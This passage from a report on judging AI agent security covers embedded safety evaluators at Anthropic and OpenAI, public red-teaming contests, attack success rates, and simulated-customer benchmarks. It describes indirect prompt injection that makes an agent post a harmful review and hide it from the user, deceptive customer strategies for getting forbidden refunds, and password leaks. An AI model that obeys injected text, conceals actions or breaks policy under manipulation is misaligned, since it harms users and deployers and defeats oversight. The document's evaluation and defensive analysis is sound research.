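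This comes close to the pledge, but it applies only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of testers, with METR in the highest. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest, where testers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers need to know an "independent evaluator's" tier to judge how much weight to give its examination of Claude.

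Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not clearly meet that standard. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture therefore has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, although it does not depend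 on any single client.

### What OpenAI did

In the weeks after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The dismissals could therefore discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, whatever the reason for them.

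OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would examine whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and Transluce would review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

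The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed public terms. The details come from Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms that Apollo announced.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
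|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
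| May explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce writes that its access in its pilot is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Apollo's access is broader, but OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Assessors might first learn from employees' discussions about a problem that nobody had thought to include in the scope.

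METR's position also differs between the two companies. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run at OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR's reports on the two companies may differ greatly in depth, so a short list of problems at OpenAI would not mean that OpenAI had fewer than the other company.

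OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the programme might well satisfy the White House accord, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He is right about the promise on the published terms, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

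### What deeper access is worth

The strongest argument for accepting a developer's terms is that outsiders cannot see some failures. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what their automated graders reward over what users ask for. Seeing that trend requires versions of the model from different stages of training, which no customer can obtain. Insiders can also correct a problem before release. When outside testers found possible flaws in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they sent Anthropic summaries so it could reproduce the results and check them against the final version.

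Outside researchers can produce public evidence even when their access is brief. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and then published a report. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More time would have improved the report, but outsiders could not have written it without OpenAI's records.

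The developer's control over who gets access is harder to correct for. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member. It can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people handling unreleased models. But even if a company never rejects a critic, evaluators know that it decides whether to invite them back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious financial tie, but it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the assessment planned for 2027.

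Publication limits restrict some findings more than others. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, if Transluce finds a serious fault only in an internal model, it can report the fault to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but cannot tell the public. A published report of a flaw has passed these limits and deserves considerable weight, more than a report that finds nothing serious. The second kind deserves more weight if the evaluator also publishes a list of what it asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce has promised to do.

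These programmes are unlikely to give a retailer much direct help. OpenAI's first assessments concern models in training and internal use, and none of the four tests whether a customer can talk an assistant into an unapproved refund. The retailer can still use the developer's figures on jailbreaks and prompt injection, along with any tests it runs on its own deployment, to assess that risk.

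## Public competitions to break AI agents

Public red-teaming competitions let almost anyone attack an AI system, often for prize money. They draw far more people than a developer can invite to its offices, and participants try the same tasks on rival companies' models.

In an early competition, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 with White House backing, 2,244 contestants tried to make eight leading chatbots produce false, biased or otherwise forbidden output. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024), 76 percent of the submissions that aimed for faulty mathematics succeeded, as did more than half of those that tried to extract a hidden credit card number or gain administrator rights at a fictitious firm. Only 20 percent of those that tried to get a chatbot to excuse human rights violations succeeded. The familiar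 trick of asking the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries. Questions that contained a false claim worked much better, because the chatbots tended to accept the claim and elaborate on it.

Contestants made 2,702 submissions, about 1.2 each, so these rates probably leave out many unsuccessful conversations. The contest also mainly tested what chatbots would say, whereas a retailer needs to know what an agent will do with its tools.

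### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan runs the Arena, an online platform for contests to break AI agents. From 8 March to 6 April 2025 it hosted an agent red-teaming challenge, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Each agent had a job, a set of tools and written rules, and the attackers had a fixed goal. For example, an agent working as a medical clerk had the records of 100 patients and had to keep each patient's data from the others. A sales agent could not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin.

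Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Gray Swan (2025) paid 161 of them a total of $171,800, with prizes for the number of successes, for speed, and for being first to break a given model on a given task. It also rewarded people who flagged harmless requests that a model had refused. The top five participants each finished with 924 "unique breaks", and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means one model broken on one task, 968 were possible, and each of the five achieved about 95% of them.

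Automatic judges made the first decision on each submission. For some tasks, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. For others, three language models read the conversation and voted. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger reasoning model, and then to a person at the UK institute. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was a co-judge.

Appeals corrected wrongful rejections, but nobody had a reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted an attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers later examined some submissions by hand and found several that the judges should not have accepted. The insulin task required the agent to overcharge knowingly, for profit. One participant instead misled the agent about the product so that the higher price seemed lawful, and the judges still counted this as a success. The total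 therefore includes some successes that a stricter judge would reject, but the organisers did not estimate how many.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 of them (about 3.5 percent) succeeded. Participants broke every model on every task. The success rate ranged from 1.47 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o at 2.41 percent. OpenAI's o3 was added late and received only about 14,000 attempts, compared with 100,000 for GPT-4o.

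*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives success rates by type of violation and by route of attack.

| Type of violation | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Breach of confidentiality | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Conflicting objectives | none | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| All types | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

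Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a forbidden action. Some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks, because Gray Swan assigned each task to only one type of attack and nobody tried to reach the same goals both ways under equal conditions. The gap is still large enough to be a good reason to test indirect attacks early.

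### Reusing attacks that worked

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They took at most five for each combination of model and task, after a stricter automatic judge had removed doubtful cases. They ran these attacks against 19 models and counted the tasks on which each model broke its rules. A single attack succeeded on 20 to 60 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attacks per task, most models broke their rules on close to 100 percent of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did no better, although neither had been part of the contest.

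These figures are far higher than 3.5 percent because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. They apply to an attacker who has a library of proven attacks for exactly these tasks. The contest rate includes failed attempts, so it is closer to what someone starting from nothing would experience. It took nearly 2,000 people one month to find the attacks, but the organisers spent only around $1,000 on running the models for their transfer experiments, in which they tried attacks found on one model against others.

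Attacks that had broken the more resistant models worked especially well on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Gray Swan co-founder Andy Zou said in a talk that the transfer rate was 15 to 50 percent, depending on the model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, he adds that the attacks also work on production systems. One template, in which only the harmful request changed each time, succeeded on 58 percent of the tasks tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. A retailer that changes its model after an attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

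The organisers also looked at whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before acting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning on, with 1.47 percent of attack attempts succeeding compared with 1.61 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly worse at its high reasoning setting, at 4.75 percent compared with 4.23 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, was no more robust than Gemini models that do not. The organisers called this evidence inconclusive, and found little connection between robustness and a model's size or general ability. The results suggest that a buyer should not treat a longer reasoning setting as a safeguard, at least for models of that generation.

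### A contest for attacks the user cannot see

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later Arena contest limited to indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping functions, in 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in eight it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The organisers treated four scenarios as a pilot and left them out of the published rates.

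Attackers usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action while keeping the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review. The attacker controls the text of an existing review on the same page and tries to make the agent post a one-star review, then tell the user that the five-star review is online. Users tend to read an agent's final reply and not its log, so such an attack could go unnoticed for a long time.

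One or two automated judges scored each submitted attempt. A program compared the agent's actions with the target action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, with a pass mark of 7. Gray Swan chose the pass mark from experience of earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program, which did not check concealment.

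Attackers broke all 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 percent of about 19,600. Across all models, the attack success rate was 4.8 percent in tool scenarios, 3.1 percent with screen control and 2.5 percent in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, more realistic tool scenarios might also produce lower rates.

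The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also satisfied the second judge, which gives the published 8.5 percent. Only 24 percent of Opus 4.5's harmful actions satisfied the second judge, so it took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, four times its published rate. An unapproved refund costs the retailer the same amount whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the rate of harmful actions is more relevant.

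Gray Swan switched off reasoning for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to be fair to models that lack a reasoning mode. The model with the best result had reasoning off and the model with the worst had it on, but the two differ in many other ways, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of reasoning. The only direct comparison came later, when the organisers replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2. With reasoning on, 30 percent worked, compared with 35 percent with it off. The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 was measured with reasoning off, so it may not apply to customers who run the model with reasoning on.

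The replay used 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario. Of these, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 percent on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The set included 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen worked on Opus. A single participant wrote a family of near-identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

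Google appears to have made its models more resistant to attacks between generations. In the replay, 16 percent of the attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro, which the organisers had added for that stage, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because participants developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, about 37 percent of the rest would still have worked against the older model.

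### What counts as an attempt

A contest's reported success rate depends on what the organisers divide by. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish a chat, in which a participant tries an attack once and sees the response, from a submission, in which the participant then asks for a verdict. The contest's 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of the 271,588 chats and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions.

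The rate per submission and the rate per chat are both correct, but they measure different things. Participants submitted what looked promising, so the rate per submission partly measures how well they recognised a success. The rate per chat is closer to an attacker's chance of success on each try, although it also counts idle experiments. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted an attack with one word changed as new.

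The same ambiguity affects the 2025 challenge. Its table lists a rate of 12.7 percent for all attacks, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.5 percent, so the table must use another denominator. It may be submissions, since the two figures are close to the two rates in the later contest. Comparing 12.7 percent from the 2025 challenge with 3.2 percent from the later contest would therefore not show that agents became four times safer. DEF CON's rates were also shares of submissions, which is one reason they look so high.

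Neither denominator includes ordinary use, so a 0.5 percent success rate for deliberate attacks does not mean that one in 200 customer emails will subvert the assistant. The retailer's expected losses also depend on how many attacks it receives, which no contest measures.

### Many attempts at the same agent

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three success rates from the indirect-injection contest.

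| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% |
| 3.2% (all models) | 28% | 96% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. At a uniform success rate of 0.5 percent, the model would have resisted every attempt in only about seven scenarios by chance, but it did so in 24. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference. The weakness was concentrated in a minority of scenarios, so the 39 percent estimate is probably too high for most tasks and too low for a few.

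Attackers can become more likely to succeed with each attempt if they learn from earlier ones. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using AI models as attackers. In their benchmark, Security Arena, the attacking model writes a message, reads the defender's answer and the scorer's feedback, and tries again in a new session, for up to 15 rounds. On three of the scenarios, they also tested attackers that could not see their earlier attempts. These won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 with the same number of tries.

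Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as attacker and as defender, in 945 battles over 21 scenarios.

| Defender | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Two of these models would have passed outright if the test had allowed only one attempt per scenario. Overall, attackers won three battles in the first round and 108 (11.4 percent) within 15 rounds. If each round had been an independent try at the first-round success rate, they would have won about 5 percent of battles. Three early wins are too few for a precise comparison, but the result is consistent with attackers learning as they go. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

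Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the averages did not show. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with 60 battles per defender. In one, the defender was a coding assistant that could see another user's password. Opus gave the password away in 30 battles and Gemini in three. In the other, the defender reviewed conference papers and the attacker forged better scores. Gemini accepted the forgery in 26 battles and Opus in none. A buyer would learn more from the scenario closest to its own use than from an overall ranking, although the researchers chose these two to repeat because the first results differed so much.

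Attackers also succeed more often when they can start afresh. Jain and colleagues ran 54 battles against defenders that forgot each attempt and 54 against defenders that remembered earlier attempts, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. Memory cut the attacker's success rate from 57 to 31 percent. A retailer that lets customers open a new chat at will makes attacks easier, unless it links conversations from the same account.

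### The same model with different defences

Security Arena also ran as a contest in March and April 2026. According to *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by Lambda, the computing company that organised the contest, 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent. All of them had to use the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. The contest therefore measured the harness, including its instructions, which a deployer can change without training a new model.

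Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, or 19.6 percent. Excluding two defenders with frequent technical failures, the best defender lost 8.5 percent of its battles and the worst lost 32.2 percent. The choice of harness made almost a fourfold difference with no change of model. The best of these defenders also gave helpful answers to 98 percent of harmless questions at the first attempt, so it did not succeed by refusing everything. But the harmless questions came from a separate set of tasks, and the records do not confirm that each team used the same version of its defender in both tests.

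The share of battles won by attackers depends heavily on the scoring rules. Attackers won 23 percent according to the labels recorded during the contest, but only 13 percent under stricter rules. For example, the stricter rules did not count it as a win when the defender seemed to have approved a repaired version of dangerous code. A scoring change of this size could be larger than the difference between two competing products.

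Small changes to a defender's instructions can also help against some attacks but not others. In a separate experiment with the three commercial models, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Attackers' success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent over six scenarios. Forged reviewer scores stopped working, but the password leaked exactly as often as before.

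### When every attack fails

If every attempt fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. Even after 300 independent failures, it could be about 1 percent, because at that rate all 300 attempts would still fail about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For *n* independent failures, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so the true rate for the 580 failed tries at DEF CON could still be about 0.5 percent.

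In a 2026 public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal its secrets (Willison, 2026). The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions not to obey emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.05 percent per attempt.

This is encouraging evidence about a live assistant with a working email account, but the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and typical. People made three attempts each on average, so they had little chance to learn gradually, which mattered in Security Arena. The result also covers only one assistant and one set of secrets, so the owner of an assistant with more tools or looser instructions could not rely on it.

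A count of zero successful attacks can also occur because the judge missed some. In one Security Arena scenario, the attacker sought confidential details about a supplier, and the main check found no successes in 45 battles. A wider search of the defenders' output found forbidden text in 24 of those battles. Some of this text repeated what the attacker had supplied, so not every case was a leak. Jain and colleagues therefore do not treat their zero counts as proof of security.

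### How contests differ from real deployments

Contest agents mostly work with simulated tools. In the indirect-injection contest, a language model generated some of the tool results and others were fixed in advance. The Security Arena defenders in the main experiment had no tools, and the judges scored the defenders' text. A real payment system might block a refund that a simulated one would complete. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally run alongside their models, which removes protection that a customer may have.

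Attackers in the indirect-injection contest also knew more than most real ones would. They saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Someone sending a malicious email to a shop would have to guess how its assistant works. However, contest attackers had only one turn, so they could not build up to a request over several messages.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but this holds only for attackers no more skilled or persistent than the contestants. In OpenAI's test on a replica of the contest, an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios held back from its training, far more than human red-teamers had, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The prizes may also have limited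 effort, since they came to less than $5 per successful attack and a thief could gain much more from one real account.

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of all activity, or around 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414. Although 464 people entered, the contest therefore tested models mainly against the habits of a few dozen skilled people. Effort was more even across models. Most faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

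Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once on its target during the contest, although the same attack does not always produce the same result. When they reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first worked, at least half worked again. The rest had succeeded partly by luck, so some of the attacks that failed would probably have worked on a second try.

Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also announces a three-week bug bounty for indirect attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that customers use. Testing these harnesses should remove much of the doubt about simulated tools. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but it is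 not a neutral judge because it co-sponsors the contest and has a model in it.

### Sponsors whose models are on trial

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the 2025 challenge and had models in it. Seven of the 22 models are anonymous in the published results at the request of the laboratories that made them. Their attack success rates were between 2.99 and 4.64 percent, but a buyer cannot tell which products those rates belong to.

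Developers were even more involved in the indirect-injection contest. Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. Simple favouritism is unlikely because participants could not see which model they were attacking, a program checked most of the harmful actions, and Claude models had also done best in the earlier challenge. Meta helped to develop the scenarios, but its SecAlign model had a clearly higher attack success rate than the Claude and GPT models.

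Sponsors of the 2025 challenge could also gain an advantage because they received all of the attacks and could train later models to resist the style that Arena participants favour. This would make the models safer, but it might improve their contest results more than their resistance to other attackers' methods. Nobody outside the companies can measure the size of this effect.

Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and uses Arena data to train its products. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company has an incentive to keep these customers, but also to report weaknesses, because it sells protection against them. In 2025 the UK institute was the final judge of appeals, which limited Gray Swan's control over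 the results but not over the design of the tasks.

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that draws on Arena attacks (Gray Swan, 2026). The company says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models.

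In the tracker's test of indirect injection, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 percent of cases within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Working with Gray Swan evidently did not prevent a bad result for Nvidia. If the 15 attacks were independent, the rates per attack would be about 0.2 and 17 percent. Even these per-attack rates cannot be compared with the contest rates, because the tracker uses different attacks and scenarios.

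### Who received the attacks

The organisers of the three agent contests made different choices about what to publish.

| Contest | Public | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 agent challenge | Results, task examples and a few sample attacks | Co-sponsors received all attacks | UK and US institutes took part in judging |
| Indirect-injection contest | Test software and 95 attacks | Partner companies received attacks on their own models and on open models | UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received everything |
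| Security Arena | Scenarios, code and records of battles | Same as the public | Same as the public |

The organisers of the ART benchmark planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to stop developers from training on the answers and attackers from copying them. For the indirect-injection contest, Gray Swan published software that lets anyone run new attacks in the same scenarios, and offered to run the full set of 2,679 attacks on request. Developers also report results on such benchmarks in their system cards, but readers usually cannot check the attacks.

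The 95 published attacks are a poor choice for buyers to use as their only test. Gray Swan chose them because they had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models, so publishing them puts few commercial products at risk. An assistant built on Claude or GPT will probably resist them all, which would reveal almost nothing about how well it resists the stronger attacks in the private set.

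Jain and colleagues could publish more because their scenarios contain only invented secrets and AI models wrote the attacks. Outsiders can rescore their battles under different rules to check the gap between 13 and 23 percent. Only Gray Swan and the two government institutes can do the same with the full indirect-injection data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the US body will use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on the design of later contests. Both institutes also commented on the indirect-injection paper before publication, so neither would be a fully independent check on the count of 8,648.

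## Simulated customers against customer-service agents

In a laboratory, one AI model can play the customer while another plays the assistant. Researchers can then repeat the same request under the same rules as often as they like, which is hard to do with human attackers. They can also simulate honest customers and count how many the same assistant wrongly turns away.

### How to build a shop for testing

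In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set out a design that many later tests have reused. Working at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, they created a fictional airline and a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written deployment policy and tools that read or change the customer database. The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as the airline's free baggage allowance, because the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

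A second language model plays the customer. It has private instructions about who it is and what it wants, and sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will settle for whichever saves more money. The researchers revised each set of instructions until the policy allowed only one correct outcome. Sometimes that outcome includes a refusal. For example, when a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

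A program grades the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as the refund amount. The wording of the conversation otherwise doesn't affect the grade. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss a broken rule. For example, if an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, the final database still matches the correct one.

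GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61 percent of the shop's tasks and 35 percent of the airline's. Removing the shop's policy from its instructions lowered its score by only about four points, so common sense had been enough for most of its successes. The airline's rules are more arbitrary, and removing them cut the score from 33 to 11 percent. The hypothetical retailer's $100 refund limit is also arbitrary, since no model could guess the figure. A good score on common-sense rules would therefore be little evidence that the retailer's assistant will obey the limit.

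### Succeeding every time

A shop needs an assistant that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance for that task is *p*ᵏ. An assistant that succeeds in 90 percent of attempts at a task will succeed in all of eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

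To estimate the measure from *n* trials with *c* successes, the researchers calculate the share of all sets of *k* trials that contain only successes, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With nine successes in ten trials, nine of the 45 sets of eight qualify, so the estimate for that task is 20 percent. This differs from 43 percent because ten trials give only a rough estimate for one task. The errors tend to even out over many tasks.

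An average also may not show that the assistant nearly always breaks a particular rule. Suppose two assistants each handle ten kinds of request and succeed 90 percent of the time overall. The first succeeds 90 percent of the time on every kind, so its score for eight trials is 43 percent. The second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, so its score is 90 percent. But if the tenth kind is a request for a refund over the limit, the second assistant pays every such refund. A buyer therefore needs the results for each rule as well as the overall score.

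GPT-4o's results in the shop were uneven in this way. With the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight trials of a task only about 2 percent of the time. The actual figure was just under 25 percent, so it must have handled some tasks almost perfectly and failed often on others.

Both measures reflect other errors as well as rule-breaking. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures, they attributed 55 percent to wrong details or information, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange, and only 25 percent to wrong decisions, where the agent had misunderstood the shop's rules or procedures.

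### The current version

Sierra has extended the test twice. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, both the agent and the customer can use tools, for example when a phone company's agent talks someone through a repair. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 114 of these telecom tasks. The current version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026 and has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*.

The newest domain is a bank whose rules are scattered across 698 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones during the conversation. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) report that the best setup, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the 97 tasks. No setup completed more than 13.4 percent of the tasks in all four trials. Even when the researchers supplied the necessary documents, the best model completed just 40 percent of the tasks, so finding the documents was only part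 of the difficulty.

About 4 percent of the failures came from agents trusting the customer too much. In one task, the customer says the bank has approved a disputed payment and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking the bank's system, which showed that the payment was still under review.

Scores have since risen. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, Qwen3.8 Max led in early December 2026 with 51.3 percent, and two other models were within a point of it. The best model therefore still fails nearly half the tasks in Sierra's own simulated bank. This makes it hard to accept Sierra's description of reliable customer service as "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement, in *Hyper-τ-bench*, its September announcement of a test for models that build agents.

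Some failures in the older tests were due to errors in the grading. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, says that some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the announcement of the current version, says that this version includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others.

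### A customer who wants what the policy forbids

The simulated customers in these tests aren't trying to cheat. Language models also tend to play customers who are too cooperative, a problem that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) replaced the cooperative customer with CRAFT, an attacking system that plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids and plans how to get it.

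CRAFT divides the customer's work among four components:

- The policy analyser reads the whole deployment policy and picks out the rules that stand in the way of the request.
- The deception planner devises a misleading account of the customer's situation.
- The avoidance adviser lists true facts that the customer should not mention because they would lead to a refusal.
- The dialogue executor talks to the agent, following the plan and adapting to the replies.

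The researchers needed tasks in which the customer could succeed only if the agent broke a rule. They gave the original 50 airline requests to an agent with no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and inspected the differences by hand. This produced 20 scenarios in which the customer wants a forbidden action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before sensitive actions, which turned 30 ordinary requests into tests of that rule. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the forbidden action. Other mistakes count as task failures but not as successful attacks.

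The table shows the airline results with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. Each per-attempt rate comes from 80 conversations, four per scenario.

| Customer's approach | Success per attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
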